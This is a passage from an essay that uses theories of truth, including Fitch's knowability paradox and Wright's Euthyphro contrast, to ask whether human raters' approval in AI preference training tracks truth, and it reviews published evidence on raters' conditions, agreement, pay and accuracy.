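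All these theories make truth something that people could in principle recognise, so many of their supporters accept that every truth can be known. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that this apparently modest claim has an absurd consequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), he had learned of the proof in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom researchers identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

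Suppose that the number of books in the village library on the evening of the discussion was even. Any of the villagers could have counted them in ten minutes, but nobody did, and nobody will ever know. Then the statement "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. Fitch's proof uses statements of this form.

1. Assume that every truth can be known.
2. Suppose that p is a truth that nobody ever knows. Then "p, and nobody ever knows p" is true.
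3. So, by step 1, it is possible for somebody to know "p, and nobody ever knows p".
4. Anyone who knew this would know both halves of it, so she would know p.
5. She would also know that nobody ever knows p. Since people can know only what is true, nobody would ever know p, including her.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so nobody could know "p, and nobody ever knows p". This contradicts step 3.
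7. So if every truth can be known, there is no truth that nobody ever knows. Every truth is known by somebody at some time.

This is plainly false of the library, and of nearly everything else that nobody counts. Putnam's theory and R1 concern acceptance rather than knowledge, but Wright reaches a similar result for them using "p, and nobody ever rationally believes p". Ideal inquirers could never accept this statement, because accepting the first half would make the second half false. R1 therefore implies that no such statement is true, and so that every truth is rationally believed by somebody at some time. Superassertibility has much the same problem with "p, and nobody ever has a warrant for p".

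Philosophers have tried several ways to avoid the conclusion. In 1982, the British philosopher Timothy Williamson suggested that people who tie truth to evidence should adopt intuitionistic logic. In this logic, showing that a statement's denial leads to a contradiction is not enough to establish the statement. Fitch's reasoning still shows that there is no truth that nobody ever knows, but it no longer follows that every truth is known by somebody.

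Wright had a separate reason for wanting intuitionistic logic. Suppose a claim is true only if evidence for it is available. No evidence is available that the number of pigeons was odd, so the claim that it was odd is not true. Then the claim that it was not odd is true, and there must be evidence for that. It seems to follow that evidence is available on one side of every question, which is absurd. The last step assumes that for any claim, evidence either is or is not available. Intuitionistic logic does not require this assumption for every claim.

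Even in intuitionistic logic, though, Fitch's assumption implies that if nobody ever knows the number of books was even, it was not even. By the same reasoning, if nobody ever knows it was not even, it was not *not* even. So if nobody ever knows either way, we get a contradiction. Williamson's intuitionist can say that not every question gets settled, but she has to deny that there is any question nobody ever settles. This is hard to accept, because whether the number of books in the library was even seems to be such a question.

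Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that someone in a different possible situation could know how things are in ours. If the boy with the kite had counted the books, he could have known that in the situation where nobody counted them, the number was even and nobody knew it. Critics ask how his thought could be about our situation in particular, since there are countless possible situations in which nobody counts them.

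Neil Tennant restricts the principle to statements that someone could know without contradiction. This blocks the proof, but critics complain that the only reason for the restriction is to avoid the paradox. Some have also constructed similar proofs that they think satisfy the restriction, though Tennant disagrees. Michael Dummett limits the principle to basic statements, which excludes compound ones like the statement about the library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on whether or where the proof goes wrong. Williamson considers the result an embarrassment for theories that overlooked a simple counterexample, not a paradox.

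Wright's repaired principle handles the case. If inquirers in good conditions examined the statement about the library, they would count the books, which would make the statement false, and they would reject it. But again, the principle implies nothing about the actual library, where nobody counted the books.

A defender of preference training could restrict R1 to the sort of claim that raters assess, since no company pays them to assess statements about what nobody will ever know. Fitch's proof would not apply to the restricted version. But she could then no longer say that truth *is* ideal endorsement, because the statement about the library is true and ideal inquirers would reject it. The restricted R1 means only that truth and ideal endorsement go together on ordinary subjects, and many correspondence theorists would agree with that.

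### What R1 adds to R2

A correspondence theorist who accepts R2 and believes that ideal inquiry is highly reliable can conclude, without R1, that raters mostly approve true answers. Without R2, R1 implies nothing about what raters approve.

An invented example shows how little R1 affects estimates of raters' accuracy. Suppose that ideal inquirers would be right on 99% of a large set of yes-or-no questions, and that raters agree with them on 80%. The raters are then right on between 79% and 81% of the questions. If R1 is correct, ideal inquirers are right on all of the questions, so raters are right on exactly 80%. R1 therefore changes the estimate by at most one percentage point, whereas raising the raters' agreement with ideal inquirers to 90% would raise their accuracy by between eight and twelve points. R1 would matter more to someone who thought that ideal inquirers were often wrong,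 but it is hard to see why that person would want raters to resemble them.

The practical dispute about training on approval therefore depends on R2. R1 would settle whether ideal inquirers could all be wrong, which is what Putnam and the metaphysical realists disagreed about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* summarises one of Putnam's arguments as follows. Realists must say either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and be false, or that words like "cat" have no remotely definite reference. Putnam thought both options absurd, but many realists accept the first.

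Wright sides with Putnam here, but he thinks common sense allows for some truths being beyond us because we are in the wrong place or time, or are not clever enough. It does not allow for a reality permanently hidden behind our experience, as things outside the cave are hidden from Plato's prisoners. In his view, a theory that was ideal by our standards could be false only if reality were hidden in this way.

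Williamson objected to Wright that even a very good cyclist might occasionally fall off in perfect conditions for no discoverable reason, and a very good observer might occasionally be wrong in the same way. Wright replied that if so, supporters of all these theories should say only that people in good conditions would *usually* be right. R1 would then need the same qualification, which would leave it very close to the correspondence theorist's view that ideal inquiry is highly reliable. On either view, a company would have the same reasons for its decisions about how much time to give its raters and whether to let them look things up.

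## Claims that approval may help to make true

R1 faced problems with claims about miscounted pigeons, uncounted library books and the inside of black holes. Someone could give it up for such subjects and keep it for others, such as manners and jokes, where people's verdicts seem to help make claims true. People also ask chatbots about these subjects, for instance when they want help wording an apology.

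### Plato's question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder and is sure that this is pious. When Socrates asks what piety is, he answers that it is whatever is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, so the same act might please Zeus and offend Cronos, and would then be both pious and impious. He adds that people can settle disagreements about numbers, sizes and weights by counting, measuring or weighing, but they quarrel about what is just, good or honourable.

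Euthyphro changes his definition of piety to what *all* the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro says the gods love them because they are pious. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has named something that happens to pious acts without explaining what piety is.

The gods' love could match piety perfectly whether they love pious things because those things are pious, or the things are pious because the gods love them. Similarly, even if raters approved every true answer and no false ones, this would not show that their approval made anything true, because they might just be excellent at recognizing true answers.

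### Wright's test

Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains how he tries to decide which answer is right for a given subject. He starts with a principle of the same form as his repair of Putnam's theory: if conditions for judging are good, a thing is red if and only if the observer judges that it is red. The observer's judgments settle the matter, rather than detect it, only if the principle meets four requirements:

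- Anyone who has the concept can know the principle just by thinking about it, without investigating how reliable observers are.
- It describes the good conditions informatively. "Whatever it takes to get the answer right" would make the principle trivially true.
- The description does not presuppose any facts of the kind that the judgments are meant to settle.
- Nothing explains why the principle meets the other requirements better than the idea that the judgments settle the matter.

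Wright thinks colour passes the test of whether good conditions for judging something can be described without presupposing the answer. Good light for judging whether an object is red is the light outdoors, away from shadows, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer needs normal sight, attention and a grasp of what "red" means. None of these conditions presupposes what colour the object is.

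Shape fails this test. To judge whether a table top is square, someone has to look at it from several positions, and its shape must not change while she does so. This condition presupposes that the table already has a shape. Wright suggests that several people could look at once from different places, which would remove the difficulty. A more serious difficulty is that anyone can measure the sides and angles, and the measurements override how the table looks. We know only from experience, not from the concept of a square, that careful looking usually agrees with measuring.

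Pain shows why the last requirement is needed. Someone who thinks she is in pain is in pain, and nobody has to investigate whether people are reliable about this. But that is because she is directly aware of the pain, not because her judgment produces it.

### The Wall, the pigeons and the note

Whether the Great Wall is visible to the naked eye from the Moon depends partly on human eyesight, but not on the approval of people reading two answers on a screen. The relevant verdicts would be those of people looking from the Moon, and even theirs would not settle the question. An astronaut might mistake a river for the Wall, and someone who knew the Wall's width, its distance and the limits of human sight could correct her from Earth.

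The claim about the pigeons fails for a different reason. Suppose good conditions require careful people to count the birds in daylight. The two clerks met these conditions and missed a bird, so we can't know by reasoning alone that careful counters get the number right. If we add that the counters must not miss any birds, the principle becomes trivial.

The neighbour's note is a harder case. Wright's nearest example is the claim that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. The judge must know Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, and must make no mistakes of fact or logic. These requirements are acceptable, but she must also be morally suitable, and we can't say who is without already making moral judgments. Wright concludes that judges do not determine moral qualities in the way that observers determine colours, although he doesn't think moral qualities are like shapes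 either.

Politeness depends more on etiquette than on morality. Someone judging the note needs to know its wording, whether the neighbour meant it sarcastically, and how many such notes he has left this month. The conditions can include these facts because none of them is about what is polite. She also needs to know the local manners. If that means she is good at telling what is polite, the conditions presuppose facts about politeness. If it means only that she grew up there, she might still misjudge the note. Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*, considers whether the demands for informative and independent conditions might conflict like this in every subject, though he thinks some subjects could satisfy both.

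Approval may help to make claims about politeness true if it comes from a community rather than a single judge. One person who grew up in the building can misjudge a note, but it is much harder to imagine a note that is polite by the building's manners although every well-informed resident would find it rude. The defender of R1 therefore has a reasonable case here. The case would be weaker for the claim that the note was *considerate*, because a whole building could be wrong about how its parties affect the family downstairs.

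A rival explanation may be that a convention makes the note polite, and the residents merely recognise that it follows the convention. Approval would still matter, since conventions survive because people keep to them and approve of others who do. But that approval came earlier, so a rater who calls the note polite today would be reporting on the convention and could be wrong.

### Jokes, words and helpful replies

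Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, argues that it makes no sense to suppose that a joke is funny but that human beings could never recognise this. This makes humour a good subject for R1, but people might still be detecting the funniness rather than creating it. To apply the same test, suppose good conditions require someone to understand the language, catch the references, pay attention and not have heard the joke before. Anna and Ben both meet these conditions, but only Anna finds the joke funny. The principle then implies that the joke is both funny and not funny, the same problem Euthyphro faced because his gods disagreed. We can't exclude Ben for having a poor sense of humour without presupposing which jokes are funny.

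Wright says that when such a disagreement can't be resolved, we hesitate to call either opinion true. Alternatively, we can say that the joke is funny to Anna but not to Ben. Each then has great authority, but over a much narrower claim, and an average of their ratings would not measure what either finds funny.

The meaning of a word depends even more clearly on a community. Many English speakers now use "nonplussed" to mean unbothered, although it used to mean bewildered. If nearly everyone in a community uses it in the newer sense, that is what it means there, even if an old dictionary defines it differently. The word gets this meaning from how people use it, not from their opinions about definitions. People can use "the" perfectly and explain it badly, so a rater choosing between two definitions is detecting a pattern of use that she and others have created. English speakers determine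 what "visible" means, but given that meaning, whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon depends on the Wall, the distance and our eyesight.

Wright gives speakers some authority over what they mean, as he does over what they intend. Someone who says that she means addition by "plus" is normally right, unless her later behaviour suggests otherwise. Wright lets us presume that she isn't deceiving herself until we have evidence that she is. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, objects that Wright's defence would work for shape too. If so, the test no longer separates the clearest case of detecting from the clearest case of settling, and we can be less certain what passing it shows.

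The person who asked is the best authority on whether she *felt* helped by a reply, as she is on whether she is in pain. She also has a good deal of authority over what she wanted from the reply, but she can be wrong about whether she got it. Suppose she asks about the Great Wall because she is writing a quiz, and the chatbot tells her that the wall is visible from the Moon. She calls the reply helpful. When a contestant corrects her, she will say that the reply was no help at all, not that it stopped being helpful that evening. If she had asked for something to cheer her up, her own verdict would come much closer to settling whether the reply helped. A hired rater has neither kind of authority, because she has to guess what someone else wanted.

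### Different kinds of truth for different subjects

If approval helps to make some claims true and not others, truth may not be the same thing in every subject. Wright defends this view, called pluralism about truth, by comparing truth with identity. A ship today is the same ship as yesterday's because it has followed a continuous path through space and time. Two lines have the same direction because they are parallel. "Same" has one meaning in both cases, but different facts make things the same.

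He argues that "true" likewise obeys the same basic principles everywhere: to assert something is to present it as true, a claim is true if and only if things are as it says, and a justified claim may still not be true. In comedy, and perhaps in morals, a claim may be true because it is superassertible. In other subjects, truth may be correspondence to facts that do not depend on our standards.

Wright gives two signs that a subject is of the second sort. The first is that when two people disagree, something must have gone wrong in how at least one of them reached their view, just as something must have gone wrong with a camera or its use if two photographs of the same scene conflict. This is true of people who disagree about the width of the Wall, but not of Anna and Ben. The second sign is that the facts explain other things besides people's beliefs about them. Ice on a pond explains why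 people think it is frozen, but also why the goldfish stay near the bottom and why someone slips. The Wall's width explains how many people can walk along it side by side. The politeness of a note explains why the neighbours smile at its writer, but only because they have noticed the politeness.

Pragmatists have usually rejected correspondence altogether because, they argue, nobody can step outside her own beliefs to compare them with the world. But they also judge ideas by their practical effects, and believing in correspondence may have useful ones. The philosopher Huw Price argued in 2003 that people who cared only about having good reasons for their own opinions would see no fault in disagreement and have little incentive to argue.

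The argument also applies to the correspondence theory of truth. Two scientists might hold rival theories, each confident that hers would pass every possible test. If passing every test guarantees that a theory is true, each can ignore the other's success. But if a true theory must fit the world, at most one of theirs is true, so each has a reason to be less sure of her own. A pragmatist can therefore accept correspondence in science, because it improves inquiry, and do without it in judgments about jokes, where stubbornness does little harm.

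Russell's objection that a useful belief may be false applies here too. The pragmatist can answer that she has no other standard for calling this belief a mere fiction, but that will satisfy only people who are already pragmatists. Either way, this version doesn't help defend the 70 raters, because even a pragmatist would now judge an answer to the question about the Great Wall by whether it fits the facts.

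Critics of pluralism ask what kind of truth belongs to a mixed claim, such as "the note was polite and the music stopped at one". Training has a similar problem. A reply that suggests wording for an apology may also state when the building's quiet hours begin. The reward model gives the whole reply one number, so even if approval were the right standard for the wording, the number would not separate approval of the wording from approval of the facts.

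### Whose approval counts

Wright notes that some people take moral standards to be local to a culture, a nation, a period or an age group. Manners seem to be local, whether or not morals are. They can also change with people's judgments in a way that colours do not. If everyone became colour-blind tomorrow, Wright says, the colours of things need not have changed, because the judgments of observers as they actually are would still count. But if everyone in a building came to find a certain kind of note rude, it would be rude to leave one there. Approval that helped to make a claim true ten years ago, or in another city, may be no guide to whether it is true here and now.

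Suppose again that 90 of 100 raters call the neighbour's note polite. Of the 85 raters who live elsewhere, 84 call it polite, but only six of the 15 from the neighbour's own community do. If developers had asked only those 15, the fitted difference would have been ln(6/9), about −0.4, and the reward model would have scored "not polite" higher. The 84 may have missed nothing about the note and may be right about how people would take it where they live.

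The people who judge humour for researchers are often a small part of the audience in question. Seven volunteers labelled *Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of harmful and harmless jokes in Arabic and English. They came from several countries in the Middle East, North Africa and North America, and all were students or graduates. They could look up unfamiliar references, which helps with understanding a joke but doesn't make them typical of Arabic speakers. Larger groups can be unbalanced too. *ManzaiSet* (2025) collected ratings of ten performances of manzai, a Japanese form of comedy, from 241 native Japanese speakers, 201 of them men. The average rating was 82 out of 100, but the researchers still found three distinct viewer profiles.

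*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) directly measured differences between groups in how they judge harmfulness, though not manners or humour. Using data from 502 raters and 299 items, the researchers fitted a model that predicts harm ratings from a rater's ethnicity, age group, gender and cultural zone. The model also accounts for some items being more harmful than others and some raters being more severe, so that neither is mistaken for a difference between groups.

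After allowing for ethnicity, age and gender, raters from the Confucian zone gave lower harm ratings than those from the comparison zone (a coefficient of −1.04, with an interval from −1.98 to −0.11). Women gave slightly higher ratings than men (0.25, from 0.00 to 0.49), and Native American raters gave higher ratings than the comparison ethnic group (0.82, from 0.03 to 1.62). The intervals for baby boomers, Generation X and Generation Z all included zero, so the study found no clear effect of age.

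The largest coefficient, −4.13 for Arab raters, is also among the least certain. Its interval runs from −7.17 to −1.09, about twelve times as wide as the one for women, which suggests that there were very few Arab raters. With so many comparisons in one model, one or two intervals might exclude zero by chance, and those for women and Native American raters only just exclude it. The study is therefore better evidence that the make-up of a pool can affect its ratings than of how any particular group judges. It also shows that we may learn little about the smaller groups in a pool of several hundred people.

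Developers could respond by training for particular audiences. *Who's Laughing Now?* (2025), a review of research on computer-generated humour, recommends using preference training to suit jokes to the people who will hear them, partly to reduce the risk of offending them. This fits the idea that whether a joke is funny depends on who hears it. Training for an audience works less well for manners, because the person who asks is often not the person whose approval matters. If someone asks a chatbot whether a note she plans to leave on her neighbours' doors will seem polite, an answer trained to suit her own taste would tell her only whether she finds it polite, when she needs to know whether her neighbours will.

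## How ratings are gathered, compared with the ideal conditions

The neighbours' approval may help make a note polite, but nobody's approval determines whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall. For questions like the second, the case for training on approval depends on R2, the premise that raters' approval approximates ideal endorsement. "Approximates" could mean that raters work in conditions like those of ideal inquirers, with time, evidence and freedom to object, or that raters usually give the verdicts ideal inquirers would give, whatever conditions the raters work in.

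People can work in nearly ideal conditions without reaching the verdict ideal inquirers would reach, and they can reach it in poor conditions. The twelve villagers who consulted their encyclopaedia in 1930 met nearly all of Habermas's conditions and were still wrong about the Wall. A rater who spends four seconds on whether Paris is the capital of France works in very poor conditions, but she gives the same answer ideal inquirers would.

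A reward model learns only from raters' verdicts, so a defender of R2 needs those verdicts to match. Researchers can check this on settled questions, where the answer is known. On most other questions they can't, and the main reason to expect a match is that raters judge in ways that usually get things right. Raters' working conditions are therefore evidence, though far from conclusive, about whether their verdicts match.

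### Six conditions

Some projects have published enough about their raters to allow a comparison with the ideal conditions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA collected to train reward models, and includes the instructions given to raters. *Cheems* (2025) is a guide to building reward models for Chinese. Two other projects used raters to test evaluation methods. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers judged legal work, and for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects graded answers about documents.

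The table sets their practice beside the conditions that Peirce, Habermas, Longino and Wright placed on endorsement.

| Condition | Ideal inquiry | Documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Anyone with a relevant observation or objection | Three to five raters for each pair of answers (Wang and colleagues) |
| Time | As long as further inquiry is fruitful | About 12 minutes to compare three answers (*Cheems*); about five minutes per judgment (*JudgmentBench*) |
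| Evidence | Everything that bears on the question | Web search, limited to free public pages (Wang and colleagues); any tools the rater needs (*Cheems*) |
| Questioning and reasons | Anyone may challenge any claim and expect an answer | A written reason of 10 to 50 words (Wang and colleagues); discussion of disputes within fixed guidelines (*Cheems*) |
| Freedom from pressure | Only the better argument counts | Possible exclusion for disagreeing too often with other raters (*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*) |
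| Revision | Anyone may reopen any verdict | Answers judged by what was known in July 2024 (Wang and colleagues) |

The times are averages. *Cheems* reports 40 comparisons in an eight-hour day, and the lawyers spent about 242 hours on 3,069 judgments.

Only three to five people saw each pair of answers in Wang and colleagues' study, although the full pool of more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions somewhat resembled Peirce's unlimited community. If one rater in a hundred knows how narrow the Great Wall is, the chance that at least one of five raters knows it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. She could tell the others in a discussion, but when raters work separately, she has only one vote in five.

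Choosing raters who know the subject improves these odds and is in the spirit of Longino's tempered equality. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, and work experience in software engineering for coding questions. GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, similarly told its raters to skip any task for which they lacked "critical expertise", though a TechCrunch report relayed by Android Authority raised concerns about Google's practice.

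Whether the time is enough depends on the question. Anyone with a search engine can settle the question about the Wall in two minutes, but twelve minutes may not be enough to check one paragraph on tax law. Ideal inquirers would stop when further checking became pointless, but a rater stops when her time runs out. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian report in which a GlobalLogic rater said her limit had fallen from 30 minutes per task to 15. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words, sometimes more. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* cites Bloomberg's reporting that raters of an earlier Google chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes.

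Of the ideal conditions, current rating practice comes closest to meeting access to evidence. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check claims online, banned them from using chatbots, and told them to prefer answers that correct a false premise in the question. For example, if someone asked which astronaut first saw the Great Wall of China from the Moon, raters should prefer an answer explaining that nobody could have. But the raters skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so a reward model trained on their ratings scores such advice by generalizing from other topics.

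The instructions also rank the qualities that raters should look for. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, and within correctness, doing what the user asked comes before factual accuracy. One example shows why this order is sensible. A user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first answer, despite its two mistakes, because it is right about what the user wanted to know. Still, the ranking allows an answer to win because it is more helpful, even if the other is slightly more accurate.

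### Reasons without replies

Habermas and Longino wanted people to give reasons so that others could criticise those reasons. Wang and colleagues' raters write a sentence or two to justify each preference, but they work independently, so no rater has to respond to another's reasons. The justifications are more useful as evidence of what raters pay attention to. Of these, 49.4% contain words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and the share rises to 62.4% for science and mathematics.

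For an earlier NVIDIA collection, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports using a language model to classify the reasons raters gave. About 90% mentioned substantive qualities, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned qualities related to flattery. This is encouraging for R2, but raters who know their instructions stress substance will naturally write about substance. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) remarks that even the people making a choice may not know why they made it. The rater who liked the confident answer about the Wall would probably have called it more informative.

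Two *Cheems* raters judge each item separately, and if they differ, they discuss it and try to agree by consulting the guidelines "rather than personal judgment". If that fails, the dispute goes to managers and finally to the developers of the algorithm. Longino wanted criticism to be able to change a community's standards, but here a rater who thinks a guideline is mistaken has to set that opinion aside.

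### Agreement among raters

In the early projects, raters often disagreed. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 76% agreement among the raters OpenAI selected for its GPT-3 work and 63% among Anthropic's. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs of answers, and found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of them, not counting cases where everyone was undecided or had only a slight preference.

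More recent agreement figures look much better. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. A weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily. The weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, while Wang and colleagues report 0.890. They credit stricter recruitment and quality control, but also dropping some verdicts. If a pair had more than three verdicts, they kept the three closest to one another, and they discarded the pair if even those three were far apart.

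Keeping three matching verdicts out of five can produce agreement where there was none. Suppose five people toss coins to decide whether answer A or answer B is better. At least three must get the same result, so if the researchers keep three matching verdicts, the raters will appear to agree perfectly on every pair. Real raters don't choose at random, and most of the dropped verdicts are probably careless ones. But a kappa calculated after such filtering is a poor measure of how much the original raters agreed.

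The filter can also remove the rater who is right. Suppose four of five raters say that the false answer about the Wall is better, and the fifth, who has done the arithmetic, says that the true answer is much better. The researchers then keep three of the four matching verdicts, and their data show a unanimous preference for the false answer. Without the filter she would still have been outvoted, but the data would have recorded her objection. Peirce wanted to include everyone who might bring a better objection, which would include the rater who did the arithmetic.

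Excluding a rater who often disagrees with others can have little effect on a study's results. The team that managed the raters for *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* could remove people for failing attention checks or for low agreement with others, and it removed one person. When the researchers put that person's 14 reviews back, their main result moved from 72.4% to 72.3%.

### Verdicts that change without a reason

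Peirce wanted endorsement to stay open to revision, but a rating records a judgement made at one time. Wang and colleagues told raters to mark down an answer that credited Spain with three European championships, because Spain had won a fourth in July 2024. If Spain wins again in 2028, "four" will be wrong, but the ratings will still favour it.

Raters also don't usually find out what happened to people who acted on the answers they approved. *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment* (Papyshev, 2025) draws on the classical pragmatists to argue that developers should derive their principles from the observed effects of AI systems instead of fixing them in advance. Raters judge a single reply too early to take such effects into account.

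Raters also change their verdicts even when the answers are identical. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". They were saying which answer they would like to receive, and that may change in three days even though the answers do not.

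Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two existing collections of ratings for cases where one person scored the same or similar text differently. In one collection, a person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, a rater gave the highest possible harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and the lowest to a reworded version of much the same request. These are extreme cases. Across three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 70.8% of raters' scores differed by 15 points or less, and 16.7% by more than 30.

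Ghafouri and colleagues found that such errors did not cancel out, because people who rated inconsistently also tended to give lower harm ratings, by about 13 points on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a reward model trained without these raters would be better. They also expect people to be more consistent when one answer is clearly better than the other, so raters comparing an accurate answer with an obviously false one may well be more consistent than these figures suggest.

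### One firm writes the instructions

Rating resembles Peirce's method of authority in some respects, because one company writes the instructions, chooses and pays the raters, and decides which ratings to keep.

Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters might have. They might extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to judge. They might provide evidence, either about the facts or about what the public thinks. Or they might represent the public, with some right to decide how a system should behave. (Coyne calls this last role "authority", but it is unrelated to Peirce's method of authority.) R2 needs raters who provide evidence about the facts. A representative sample of the public may have a right to decide how blunt a chatbot should be, but that right doesn't extend to questions of fact, such as what is visible from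 the Moon.

Coyne's main example of raters who extend the designers' judgments is InstructGPT, the 2022 project in which OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not select them for agreement. Some researchers still screen raters for agreement with themselves, at least for narrower tasks. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a study of how confident chatbots sound, researchers tested 15 people per language and kept the six whose labels best matched their own.

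Such screening can make ratings more accurate. If OpenAI's researchers knew that the Wall is not visible from the Moon, a test that included the question would have counted against the 70 raters who thought it was. But then the accuracy of the ratings depends on what the researchers already believed. R2 becomes a claim about how closely the designers' opinions match those of ideal inquirers, and the screening misses any mistake the designers make. Coyne allows for a better arrangement, in which the designers want the ratings to track the facts. They would then have a reason to choose knowledgeable raters and to listen when those raters disagreed with them.

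Pay and job security can also influence what raters approve. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's raters in the United States earned $16 to $21 an hour. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports $35 an hour, and *JudgmentBench* valued most of its lawyers' time at $125 an hour. The form of payment may affect raters' judgments, though low pay doesn't make them wrong. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), external workers who wrote sample conversations were paid only for those that reviewers accepted, and sometimes had to redo rejected work without pay. A rater paid this way would have a financial reason to guess what the reviewer wanted. Fortune (2025) reports on a union's legal complaint accusing GlobalLogic of silencing workers over pay. One of the firm's senior raters said that workers who challenge the status quo are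 "intimidated or fired".

It is less clear how much of this affects the models. Google says that its raters help it measure quality and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". According to Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report, internal documents seen by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using the ratings to train an automatic rater.

The comparison with Peirce's method of authority fails in one important respect, because his authorities keep people ignorant, whereas Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to look things up. When a rater looks up the width of the Wall, something other than the company's opinion affects her verdict, which is what Peirce wanted from the method of science. The comparison fits better where nothing can be looked up, such as how much caution a reply should show, and where raters expect to lose work if they disagree. Most rating projects probably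 include both kinds of case.

### How often raters pick the accurate answer

Several experiments have tested the ratings themselves, before any model was trained on them. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers and experts compared answers with known faults. The results are given as Elo scores, as in chess, where the difference between two scores predicts how often each side will win. For accuracy, the crowdworkers' comparisons gave short correct answers a score of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors 955, which means they would pick the correct answer about 51 times in 100. The experts were much better at spotting the errors, though they missed some.

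Confident wording makes errors harder to see. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive models' answers were and compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts found. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer was assertive. In unassertive answers, they marked more factual errors than in ordinary ones, although the experts found fewer. Raters were therefore more likely to notice real errors in hedged answers, and also to mark errors that were not there.

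Those models were much weaker than today's, so their errors may have been easier to spot. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small but more recent test, in which raters compared pairs of answers with the relevant background material in front of them. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. In 41 of the other 57 pairs, or 72% (margin of error 59% to 82%), they preferred the answer that an automatic judge had scored as more correct. The automatic judge can also be wrong, so the 72% measures how often it agreed with the raters, not how accurate they were.

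Citations offer another test, because a citation either supports a claim or doesn't. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who put their own questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better reply. They used a language model to check the citations in about 800 of the conversations, then fitted the same kind of model that turns votes into rewards, adding terms for features of the replies. Each standardised unit of supporting citations raised a reply's score by 0.285, and each unit of irrelevant citations raised it by 0.273. A reply one unit ahead of its rival on either measure would win about 57% of the time. Users apparently rewarded the presence of citations and paid little attention to whether they supported the claims.

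Hou and colleagues found a different pattern in 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers who had access to the cited papers. These raters slightly preferred replies that drew on more varied sources, but a reply one standard deviation ahead in total citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. In a set of 169 comparisons, people with doctoral-level training also marked replies down when the citations in the text did not match the list at the end.

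The two studies suggest that knowledgeable raters with access to the evidence judge differently from ordinary users, and in a direction that ideal inquirers would probably approve of. They don't show that checking sources corrects the mistake that the *Search Arena* users made. The scientists also knew the field, the questions were scholarly, and raters with access to a paper may not have opened it. Both studies analyze choices that people made anyway, and neither assigned some raters to check sources and others not to.

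Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If each comparison has a right answer, and experts and users make mistakes independently and are each right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. So p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8. If the experts were never wrong, the users would be right only 68% of the time. Assuming independence favors the users, because people who learned the same false story about the Wall at school will agree and both be wrong. Miroyan and colleagues also point out that many of the questions had no single right answer. So 68% to 80% is at best a rough estimate of how often such users pick the better reply.

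### What raters bring with them

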